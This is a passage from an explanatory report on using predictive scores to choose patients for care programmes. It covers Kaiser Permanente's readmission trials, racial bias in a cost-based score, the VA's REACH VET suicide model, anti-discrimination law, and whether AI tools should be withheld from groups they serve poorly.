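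1. They took 14,839 patients from 2010 who had no care management. Using these patients' ages, illnesses, medicines, hospital use and past costs, they fitted a regression to predict spending over the next six months.
2. They applied this regression to 23,455 patients who did have care management in 2011 and 2012, to estimate what each would have cost without it.
3. They subtracted this expected spending from actual spending. If a woman's expected cost was $2,000 a month and her actual cost was $1,400, she counted as a saving of $600 a month.
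4. They fitted a second regression to predict this difference from what the records contained before care management began. For a new patient, the result is the expected saving in dollars per month.

The organisation gives priority to people with a score of at least 200. In May 2017, that was about 12,900 of 1.75 million people, or 0.7%. Severe illness did not guarantee a score that high, and only 11% of people in one group with diabetes on dialysis reached it. The best predictors were how regularly patients filled their prescriptions, how often they visited emergency departments, and how far their past spending exceeded what would be expected from their illnesses.

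DuBard and Jackson then compared this score with other ways of choosing 5,000 patients from the same records.

| How the 5,000 patients were chosen | Estimated saving per patient over six months |
|---|---|
| Highest impactability score | $5,922 |
| Most emergency department visits | $2,748 |
| Most hospital admissions | $2,178 |
| Highest score on a standard measure of expected cost | $1,650 |
| At random from those with a previous preventable visit | $1,470 |

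The advantage is probably exaggerated, because DuBard and Jackson tested the score on the same patients they had used to build it. Regression to the mean may also have inflated the savings. For the program's patients, the "before" period was the six months until care management began, which was probably a bad time for many of them. For every control patient, it ended on 1 January 2011, an arbitrary date. Spending would therefore tend to fall further among the program's patients even if the program did nothing. DuBard and Jackson argue that any remaining bias should affect all the targeting methods about equally. But the impactability score is higher for people whose spending was unusually high for their illnesses, and their spending would tend to fall the most anyway.

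The figures also leave out the cost of providing the care. Because the score measures savings rather than health, it may undervalue patients who need care but get little of it.

### A score moved to a new program

In *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a benefit score still works when the program changes. UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, had built a score to predict how much its case management program would reduce a patient's Medicare costs. That program served mostly high-risk patients, whom a nurse and a social worker contacted about three times a month. In 2018, UW Health used the score to help choose patients for a new program, in which a nurse at the patient's own clinic contacted them about once a month.

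The researchers matched 830 patients in the new programme with similar patients who were not in it. They counted unplanned hospital events, meaning admissions, short observation stays and emergency visits.

| Patients in the new program | Change in unplanned events per 100 patients in a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, high predicted benefit | 65 fewer | 1 to 128 fewer |
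| High risk, low or no predicted benefit | 11 fewer | 100 fewer to 64 more |
| Moderate risk, high predicted benefit | 72 more | no change to 156 more |
| Moderate risk, low or no predicted benefit | 47 more | 8 fewer to 112 more |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the score carried over to high-risk patients but not to moderate-risk ones. Even the high-risk finding is uncertain. The result for high-risk patients with a high score (top row) only just excludes no effect, and its interval overlaps heavily with the interval for those with a low score (the row below), so the study doesn't show that the high-score patients gained more. Medicare savings were also unclear in every group.

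The results for moderate-risk patients are more worrying. The score predicted that some of them would benefit, yet they may have had more hospital events than similar patients outside the program. Smith and colleagues had built the score mostly on data from high-risk patients, then used it to predict how a different kind of patient would respond. Kaiser Permanente had the same problem.

### Kaiser Permanente starts with high-risk patients

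Kaiser Permanente introduced its Transitions Program at 21 hospitals in Northern California between January 2016 and May 2017. Each morning, software estimated each patient's risk of dying or having an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. Patients with a risk of 25% or more got a case manager, who was supposed to phone within two days of their return home, arrange an appointment with their doctor and call weekly for a month. Patients above 45% were supposed to get more frequent calls. Kaiser's managers set both cut-offs according to how many staff they had.

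*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.5 million hospital stays. It compared the change in readmissions after the programme's launch among patients whose predicted risk was above 25% with the change among patients below that cut-off, who got usual care. This difference-in-differences method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the programme. The programme was associated with a fall of 2.5 percentage points (2.0 to 3.1) from a readmission rate of 26.9%, or one readmission prevented for every 40 patients. A regression discontinuity at the 25% cut-off gave a similar reduction of 2.7 points.

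These results are good for a set of phone calls, perhaps suspiciously good. Where enrolment data were available, staff had enrolled only 35.7% of the patients assigned to the program. If only those patients benefited, their risk of readmission must have fallen by about 7 percentage points, or a quarter.

The program seemed to do less for patients above 45%. Their odds ratio for readmission was 0.97 (0.89 to 1.06), compared with 0.91 for everyone in the program, but that interval includes 0.91, so the difference could be chance. The researchers also found no significant jump in outcomes at the 45% cut-off. However, patients on both sides of the cut-off were in the program, so this comparison measures only the effect of the extra calls. Staff made hardly any extra calls. Enrolled patients above 45% had an average of 5.8 contacts, compared with 5.6 for those between 25% and 45%.

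### A projection of four times the benefit

*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020), a separate analysis of the same hospital stays, used a causal forest to predict how much the program would help each patient. Predicted effects were largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35%, many of whom were below the cut-off, and shrank at higher risk.

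They then estimated how many readmissions Kaiser could have prevented in 2018 by choosing the patients with the largest predicted benefit in each band of risk, instead of everyone with a risk above 25%.

| Who gets the program | Patients | Readmissions prevented in a year | Reported number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,246 | 33 |
| Top 10% by predicted benefit in each risk band | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
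| Top 20% | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

The abstract highlights the last row, which has nearly four times as many prevented readmissions as the first, but also more than two and a half times as many patients. With about the same number of patients, the projected gain is still twofold.

The main difficulty is the positivity problem described earlier, since the data contained no treated patients with a risk score below 25%. The researchers argue that no single characteristic decides the score, so a patient just below the cut-off resembles treated patients in most ways. That is plausible at 23% but much less so at 8%. In the largest version of the new policy, about 80% of the patients would be below 25%, so most of the projected benefit depends on patients at risk levels where nobody in the data had been treated.

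Marafino and colleagues checked that their method gave a total for the existing program close to an earlier estimate of 1,210. The match is reassuring about the method's estimates for patients above 25% risk, but it does not test the estimates for other patients.

They also found that the program might increase readmissions by up to 2.5 points for some patients who were very ill when they left hospital. They suggested that these readmissions could be necessary, because case managers tell patients which symptoms mean they should return. If so, choosing patients only by the predicted reduction in readmissions would exclude some whom the program helps in other ways.

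### The randomised trial

Kaiser then tested a benefit score in a randomised trial, which few health systems have done. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 19 hospitals between May and December 2022. The trial used a new model, the Predicted Benefit Intervention score, a T-learner built from two simple regressions. Patients were eligible if their risk was below 25% and their predicted benefit met their hospital's cut-off, which depended on staff capacity. A computer assigned 9,959 of them to the Transitions Program or to usual care.

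Within 30 days, 7.7% of patients in the program arm and 8.2% in the usual-care arm had an unplanned readmission. The risk ratio was 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07), so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a small harm.

If the difference of 0.5 percentage points is real, the program would have to be offered to about 200 patients to prevent one readmission. The confidence interval runs from about 1.6 points fewer readmissions to 0.6 points more, so even the most favourable estimate is about 64 patients. The earlier projections of 13 to 23 patients came from a different model and covered all levels of risk, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

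The result also gives Kaiser no reason to move places from high-risk patients to low-risk ones. Patients with a risk above 25% seemed to gain 2.5 points, five times as much as the low-risk patients. The relative reductions were about 9% for high-risk patients and 6% for low-risk ones, as one would expect if the program removed a similar share of everyone's risk. This comparison is rough, because only the low-risk figure comes from a randomised trial, and it is very imprecise. Extending the program to low-risk patients makes more sense if there are places to spare.

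### Crossover and a shortage of events

Many patients in the program arm never got the program. Some declined, and case managers closed other referrals, for example because a patient already had nurses visiting at home or needed specialist help with alcohol. Only four control patients were referred to the program. Both problems make the two arms more alike, which hides part of any effect the program had.

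To allow for this, the researchers kept only patients in both arms who were likely to enrol, as in the Camden reanalysis. The risk ratio hardly changed, at 0.95 (0.81 to 1.11), so crossover doesn't seem to have hidden a large benefit.

A bigger reason for the uncertainty is that too few patients were readmitted. The researchers had planned for about 9,000 patients, to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction. By the formula given earlier, that is enough if about a quarter of patients have the outcome, as in the original high-risk group. Only 8.2% did in the usual-care arm, and at that rate the trial would have needed about 33,500 patients, even with no crossover.

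### A fall that happened in both arms

Marafino and colleagues put more weight on a before-and-after comparison. They divided the number of readmissions by the number the risk model predicted. The ratio was 0.97 in the three years before the trial, 0.79 during it and 0.81 in the six months afterwards, when all eligible patients could get the program. They see this as a sign of lasting improvement.

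The trial's control group makes that doubtful. Before the trial, 10.2% of comparable patients died or were readmitted within 30 days. During the trial, the figure was 7.7% in the program arm and 8.3% in the usual-care arm. The rate therefore fell about three quarters as much among patients who were not offered the program as among those who were. The earlier period also included the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals and their patients were unusual.

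Records from before the trial also show how misleading comparisons without randomisation can be. Case managers had picked some low-risk patients for the programme by hand. Those patients were 15% more likely to die or be readmitted than similar patients who were not picked, even after adjustment for recorded differences. The most likely explanation is that case managers noticed problems that were not in the records.

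### The ranking remains untested

Even a clear benefit would not have shown that the score ranks patients correctly, because the trial randomised only patients with a high predicted benefit. Patients with a low predicted benefit might have had the same 6% reduction. Analysts could check whether patients with the highest scores gained more than those just above the cut-off, but with 793 readmissions and a small overall effect, the comparison would probably be uninformative.

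In their 2020 paper, Marafino and colleagues outlined a better test, with three randomised groups. The first would use the existing 25% risk cut-off, the second would choose patients by predicted benefit, and the third would offer the programme to patients with a risk of 10% to 25%. If the second group did no better than the third, Kaiser could get the same result by lowering its risk cut-off, without a benefit score.

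## Is selection by score fair across patient groups?

Some groups usually get more places than others, whether a hospital ranks patients by risk or by predicted benefit. Sometimes the score is too low for one group, and correcting it helps that group and prevents more events. In other cases the score is accurate and the groups differ in risk, so giving them equal places prevents fewer events.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

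In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for care programs like those in the previous section. By industry estimates, such scores covered about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked family doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

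The score did not use race as an input, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

The developers had trained the score to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. A score that predicts cost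 accurately therefore understates how ill Black patients are. A hospital that checked the score's calibration by race using only costs would have found little wrong.

To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better score would probably produce a smaller change. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no score can predict perfectly, and it brought in only Black patients from below the cut-off, even if some white patients there were just as sick.

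The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new scores on the same data, changing only the outcome that each one predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
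| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients accounted for less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which a care program tries to reduce. Predicting avoidable cost raised both the Black share and the share of avoidable spending, so a hospital could make selection both fairer and better suited to the program.

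Doctors did little to correct the original score, although they had a say in who joined. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed the score to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

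The new scores still measure need rather than benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the two are linked because benefit is harder to predict. The Camden trial gives reason to doubt that link.

### Errors in the measurements

A score can also be unfair because its inputs are less accurate for some patients. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, can read too high in people with darker skin. NEWS, the early warning score described earlier, normally gives 2 points for an oxygen level of 93% and 1 point for 95%. If a patient's true level is 93% but the clip reads 95%, a score that should be 5 will be 4, just below the English threshold for urgent review.

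Leaving race out of a model doesn't prevent these errors, and including it can help or harm. Zhao and colleagues report that some older heart disease scores were unevenly calibrated across white, South Asian and Black patients in Britain. Newer British scores include ethnicity and deprivation, and their developers checked calibration in each group. But critics have questioned an adjustment for Black patients in kidney function formulas, because it may affect who gets specialist care or a transplant. A hospital can judge such an adjustment by whether it makes the estimates more accurate.

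### When equal places prevent fewer events

Suppose a program has 1,000 places for two groups of 1,000 patients each. Everyone in group A has a 20% risk of an event, everyone in group B has a 16% risk, and the program removes 25% of each patient's risk.

Giving every place to group A prevents 50 events. Splitting the places equally prevents 25 in group A and 20 in group B, which is 5 fewer in total. The score is correct, so improving it will not remove the conflict between preventing the most events and giving the groups equal places. Each place moved from A to B replaces a gain of 5 percentage points with a gain of 4. The hospital can justify the move if it values a gain in group B at least 25% more than an equal gain in group A, perhaps because people in group B tend to die younger.

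Now suppose that group B's true risk is 24% but the score understates it as 16%. The hospital still gives every place to group A and prevents 50 events. If it corrects the score, it gives every place to group B and prevents 60. In this case the fairer choice also prevents more events, because group B has the higher true risk. Splitting the places equally without correcting the score would prevent 55 events, making up only half of the 10-event loss.

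The scores are the same in both cases, so the hospital has to compare them with what happens to patients in each group. The outcome it uses must also be reliable. If people in group B are less likely to be admitted when they fall ill, a score that predicts admissions could look perfectly calibrated at 16% even though 24% of the group become seriously ill.

### Competing standards of fairness

Real groups contain people at different levels of risk, so fairness can be defined in more ways. Suppose group A has 500 patients at 30% risk and 500 at 10%, while group B has 300 at 30% and 700 at 10%. The average risks are still 20% and 16%. The program has 800 places and again removes 25% of each selected patient's risk. In this table, sensitivity is the share of a group's events that would occur among the selected patients if there were no program.

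| Standard | Places for A | Places for B | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cut-offs: the same risk qualifies a patient in either group | 500 | 300 | 75% | 56% | 60 |
| Equal sensitivity | 412 | 388 | 62% | 62% | 56 |
| Equal shares: the same proportion of each group gets a place | 400 | 400 | 60% | 63% | 55 |
| Priority to the worst off, if group B is much poorer | 0 | 800 | 0% | 88% | 35 |
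| Largest total benefit | 500 | 300 | 75% | 56% | 60 |

Using the same cut-off for both groups treats patients with the same risk alike, and here it also prevents the most events. But it catches a smaller share of group B's events, because more of those events happen to people at low risk. To make sensitivity equal, the hospital has to pass over 88 people in group A who have a 30% risk and select 88 people in group B who have a 10% risk.

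Using the same cut-off for both groups also gives them different false-alarm rates. Among patients who would never have had an event, the tool selects 44% of group A and 25% of group B. As Obermeyer and colleagues note, researchers increasingly recognise that a score cannot meet every standard of fairness at once. Without perfect prediction, which no hospital has, a score that is calibrated in two groups with different baseline risks will usually miss events or raise false alarms at different rates.

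Unequal sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of unfairness by itself. It is still worth investigating, because a score that is less accurate for one group can also cause it.

The effect of giving priority to the worst off depends on what "worst off" means. If it means the highest risk of the event, the result is the same as with equal cut-offs. If it means poverty or a shorter life expectancy, the hospital may prevent many fewer events, as in the table. A milder version gives priority to the poorer group only when patients have similar risks. With 600 places, for example, the hospital could take all 300 high-risk patients in group B and 300 of the 500 in group A, and still prevent as many events as possible.

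When the intervention works better in one group, using the same risk cut-off for every group conflicts with achieving the largest total benefit. If the program removed 25% of the risk in group A but only 8% in group B, it would lower risk by 2.5 percentage points for a group A patient at 10% risk and by 2.4 points for a group B patient at 30%. To prevent the most events, the hospital would have to put the lower-risk patient first. The same problem arose earlier with the estimated effects of cholesterol-lowering drugs on men and women. Calculating net benefit separately for each group makes the conflict easier to see.

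### When predicted benefit is low because the service is poor

Ranking patients by predicted benefit can give the lowest priority to those whom existing services fail. Suppose nurses phone patients after they leave hospital. For patients with a stable address and phone number, the calls lower the risk of readmission from 25% to 20%. For patients who often move and change numbers, the calls lower it only from 30% to 29%, because nurses seldom reach them. A benefit score based on this program would correctly predict a reduction of 1 percentage point for the second group and rank them last, although they have the higher risk.

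Existing scores could have this effect. North Carolina's impactability score, for example, relies partly on how regularly patients fill their prescriptions, which can depend on money and transport.

Scores that predict savings can also undervalue these patients, because care programs tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home while preventing emergencies, as Obermeyer and colleagues note.

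The usual reply is that the program should change. Suppose in-person visits from an outreach worker could lower the hard-to-reach patients' risk from 30% to 24%. That 6-point reduction would be larger than the one other patients get from phone calls. A score based only on phone calls can't predict this, because nobody in the data had a visit. If the hospital stops offering help to these patients, it will never collect the data that could change their ranking.

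A better program doesn't always remove the conflict. If a visit costs as much as phone calls for three patients, the same money buys 6 points for one hard-to-reach patient or 5 points for each of three others. The hospital would still have to decide how much more the hard-to-reach patient's gain should count. But it would be choosing between two services that work, instead of excluding people because phone calls failed. A hospital therefore has good reason to test a different service for patients with high risk and low predicted benefit.

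### Men and women in REACH VET

Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) describes REACH VET, a suicide prevention program at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every month, a model scans health records to identify veterans in the top 0.1% of suicide risk. Coordinators then work with each veteran's clinicians to make contact and plan further care.

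The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, reported that the model favoured white men. The model's 61 variables included being "divorced and male" and "widowed and male", but none gave a similar preference to any group of women. The model also left out sexual trauma during military service and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, had already recommended adding risk factors for sexual trauma, according to Government Executive (2024).

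Matthew Miller, the department's head of suicide prevention, replied that staff had considered sexual trauma but found that other variables predicted suicide better. Being male predicted suicide, and divorce or the death of a spouse predicted it in men but not in women. Male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, so an accurate model with one cut-off should select a larger share of men than of women. The suicide rate among female veterans rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the rise among male veterans, but remained lower than the men's rate.

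Miller's answer leaves open whether the model was accurate for women. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell the department's clinicians that they experienced military sexual trauma. Women make up roughly 9% of the patients, so only about 5% of all patients report this history. When developers judge a model by its accuracy across all patients, a variable that is important for women can add little.

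Suppose a third of 1,000 women have a 2% risk because of past trauma and the rest have a 0.5% risk. A model that omits past trauma gives them all a score of 1%, which is the correct average, so the model looks perfectly calibrated among women. But with a cut-off of 1.5%, it selects none of them. Adding past trauma to the model identifies the 333 women at high risk, without any special allowance for women as a group.

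The department began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The new model includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, and *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says that the developers used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors. It also says that the model performs equitably across demographic groups, but does not specify the standard of fairness.

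Adding trauma as a predictor could improve accuracy by giving the model information it lacked about some women, while removing race could reduce accuracy. If white veterans have a higher risk than other veterans with similar records, the new scores may be too low for white veterans and too high for the others, though the remaining predictors may make up for much of the lost information.

Even a perfectly fair list would reach few of the veterans who die by suicide. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive that patients with the top 0.1% of scores account for only 2% to 3% of suicides among the department's patients. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides overall and 82.4% among veterans involved with the justice system. Its sensitivity was about nine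 times as high for justice-involved veterans as overall, largely because more of them had very high scores.

The model's cut-off also varies by location. McCarthy explains that the program selects the top 0.1% of patients at each facility rather than nationally. A veteran can therefore qualify at one hospital but not, with the same score, at another that has more patients at very high risk. This spreads the work in proportion to each hospital's number of patients, but makes the cut-offs unequal.

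It is unclear how much a veteran loses by not being selected. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* found that the program was associated with more completed appointments, more safety plans and fewer documented suicide attempts. McCarthy reports that neither that study nor a later analysis found a reduction in deaths. Suicide is rare, so even a useful reduction would be hard to detect.

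### Reminder calls that narrowed a racial gap

A randomised test of reminder calls suggests that a score can also reduce an existing inequality. In *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders*, Tarabichi and colleagues (2023) studied primary care patients in an American health system that serves many people on low incomes. A model predicted each patient's chance of missing an appointment. The researchers randomly assigned patients with a chance of 15% or more to either the usual automated reminders or those reminders plus a phone call from staff.

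Across 5,840 appointments, patients assigned to calls missed 33% and the other patients missed 36%. Black patients missed 36% with the calls and 42% without them, while white patients had no significant reduction. The calls therefore narrowed the gap between Black and white patients, even though the hospital used the same cut-off for everyone.

Black patients' higher starting rate explains only part of their larger gain. If calls had changed everyone's odds by the same factor as in the trial overall, Black patients' rate would have fallen from 42% to about 39%. The further drop to 36% could be chance, or automated reminders may have worked less well for Black patients. The trial doesn't prove that calls help Black patients more than white patients.

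Fairness depends as much on what staff do with the score as on whom it selects. In the trial, a high score brought extra help. A clinic could instead use the same predictions to double-book, giving a second patient the same slot as someone who is likely to miss the appointment. If both arrived, they would wait longer or have less time with the doctor. Black patients would bear more of that burden if they had higher scores.

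### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this prohibition to software and other tools that support decisions about patients. The rule's requirements for these tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025).

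The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from using these tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use variables that measure any of these characteristics, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, regulates how providers use the tools rather than the tools themselves, so a hospital can't leave compliance to its software supplier.

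The rule doesn't ban the use of race or sex in a model, and it doesn't choose between equal cut-offs, equal sensitivity and the other standards. The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, which leaves a gap, because the cost score harmed Black patients without using race. A hospital would have had to examine that score anyway because it used age and sex, but a score based only on past costs and diagnoses might be missed. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

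The legal position in late 2026 is less certain because HHS has changed how it enforces Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, a related law that prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that stops the department from relying on disparate impact to find such discrimination. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The cost score is a clear example, because its developers left race out and the harm came from predicting the wrong outcome.

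Section 1557 is a separate law, and its rule on decision support was still in the federal regulations in February 2026. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may make it harder for HHS to act against a tool that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients, though the extent of this effect is unsettled.

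## Should a tool be withheld from groups for whom it works less well?

A model trained mostly on one kind of patient may make more mistakes with others. *One Size Fits None* (2025) found that such gaps were common in three clinical tasks and that overall accuracy figures often hid them. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal checks for them are rare, even though American regulators have authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI.

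A developer who finds that a tool works less well for some groups can delay it until it works for everyone, release it for everyone anyway, or release it only for the groups in which it works well. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend the last option, selective deployment, in some circumstances.

### The argument from breast cancer

Their clearest case is a model that predicts how patients with breast cancer will do under different treatments. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. Only one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, so data on men are scarce, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that results for women may not apply to men. The argument for using the model only for women has four steps:

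1. Women with breast cancer need better predictions now. The disease kills almost 45,000 Americans a year.
2. Leaving men out does not make them worse off, because they keep the care they already have.
3. Including men could harm them by recommending the wrong treatment, and might also make the model less accurate for women.
4. Waiting for a model that works for men would take a benefit away from women without giving men anything. Philosophers call this levelling down.

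The second step matters most. Men with breast cancer are 35% more likely to die of it than women are, so the care they keep when the model is withheld is not especially good. But withholding the model doesn't make that care worse, at least at first.

### Does it also hold for melanoma?

Melanoma is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients as in dark-skinned patients, who tend to be diagnosed later and have worse outcomes. The case is similar to breast cancer, except that dark-skinned patients have also suffered historic injustice, including abuse by medical researchers. That injustice may be one reason the data are missing.

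Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss DermAssist, a Google smartphone app for skin conditions released in Europe in 2021. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its underlying model, and one of the 4,146 used to validate it, came from people with the darkest skin type. The model covered 26 conditions, so the data included no examples of many of them from this group. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but there are no public figures on the app's accuracy in real use.

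Their answer therefore depends on whether the app does dark-skinned users more good than harm. If it raises many false alarms but leads to enough early treatment to outweigh the harm, Google should offer it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group. If it does more harm than good, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned users while Google urgently collects more data.

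They reject a comparison between withholding a tool from a group and refusing emergency care by race. A hospital can end that refusal by changing its policy, but no policy can produce an accurate model from data that don't exist. They concede that the distinction isn't clear-cut, since the data may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to collect them. They also agree that worse-off groups deserve priority, but think a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh it.

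The case for excluding a group is strongest when exclusion does no extra harm, when the excluded patients can get good care in other ways, and when nobody can collect the missing data soon. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn against extending their conclusion to common conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Their warning is relevant to hospitals because many hospital tools predict common events, such as readmission. A large hospital can often collect data on these events fairly quickly, so the argument supports a short exclusion at most.

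Excluded patients are owed an honest explanation and a date by which they can expect to be included. In the meantime, they should have easier and cheaper access to clinicians better trained to assess them. Developers should collect data on them even if it costs more per person. Vandersluis and Savulescu also want regulators to check that each exclusion has a good scientific reason and that developers keep their promises. Otherwise, companies could save money by building a version for the majority and never finishing the rest.

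### Deferring patients instead of excluding groups

The groups that a tool serves badly may not be the obvious ones. Ruffle and colleagues studied models that outline tumours on scans and found that the tumour's type, its grade and how much of it surgeons had removed predicted the models' accuracy better than the choice of model did. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to find individual patients for whom a prediction is unreliable and pass them to a clinician.

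Developers can identify patients whose scores may be unreliable by measuring how uncertain the model is. For example, they could train ten versions of a model on slightly different samples of patients. Suppose the versions put one patient's risk of a clot between 11% and 13%, and another's between 3% and 30%. A tool with a 5% cut-off can use the first patient's score but leave the second patient to a doctor, because the second range includes the cut-off. Developers can also train a separate detector to flag patients whose records look unlike the training data. A third option is to filter out poor-quality records before training, then not score new patients whose records fail the same test.

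In the breast cancer example, a rule based on sex sends every man to a clinician and no women. Deferral could also send a very young woman with an unusual tumour to a clinician, and it could let the model score a patient from a small group if it can handle that patient's case. Deferral doesn't require anyone to record the patient's race or decide which groups count.

The safeguard can fail for the same patients as the model. A model trained on almost no images of dark skin may give wrong answers about it with high confidence. Even a mathematical guarantee can hide this problem. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible answers (cancer, harmless, or both), chosen so that the sets contain the right answer for, say, 90% of patients. But the standard guarantee is an average across all patients, so it would still hold if the sets were right for 92% of a group that makes up 95%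 of patients and only 52% of the remaining 5%.

Goetz and colleagues therefore recommend always involving a clinician when the result directly affects a patient. But clinicians may not notice the problem either. In *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, researchers asked doctors in Singapore about an antibiotic recommendation tool trained on data from local patients. The hypothetical patient was a tourist from South India who might have a different kind of infection. Fourteen doctors (47%) noticed the problem only after the interviewer prompted them, and another six never addressed it.

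Deferral can also be unfair. If a tool defers 5% of one group and 40% of another, and deferred patients wait longer, the second group will get slower care even though no rule mentions that group.

### Compared with what?

A tool that is less accurate for one group may still be better than what that group has now. Suppose clinicians find 80% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, and a tool that would replace them finds 90% in group A. If the tool finds 75% in group B, the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 15, but withholding it from group B would mean missing 5 more of every 100 cancers in that group. If it finds only 60% in group B, using it would mean missing 10 more. Neither result depends on the tool's accuracy in group A. When a tool advises clinicians instead of replacing them, the comparison should be between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it.

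*The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to software that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In Singapore, the software found 100% of the cases needing referral among Chinese patients, 99.3% among Indian patients and 97.1% among Malay patients. The staff who normally grade the photographs can find as few as 90%. Muyskens and colleagues conclude that Singapore may use the software even if it widens the gap between groups, because Malay patients also gain.

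Muyskens and colleagues also describe the software and the graders as about equally good at finding disease, so the 90% figure for graders may be too low and that gain may be overstated. The software also raises far more false alarms. It correctly clears 82% of healthy Malay patients, compared with 99% for graders. The results also depend on how the software and graders are combined, as in this example of 1,000 Malay patients, 100 of whom need referral.

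| Who decides | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Graders alone | 90 | 9 |
| Software alone | 97 | 162 |
| Software first, then graders check the patients it flags | about 87 | about 2 |

The last row assumes that the software and the graders make unrelated mistakes. The arrangement it describes is closest to how the developers meant the software to work, and it finds fewer cases than the graders would alone, unless a lighter workload makes the graders more accurate. The software saves staff time that could be used for more screening, but the seven extra cases are found only if its referrals go ahead unchecked.

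Increased screening could matter far more to Malay patients than the difference in accuracy. They make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to a specialist. Muyskens and colleagues estimate that, if low attendance at screening explains that shortfall, the software would lower the Malay share of referrals only slightly, to 7.1%.

### Skin cancer software in the NHS

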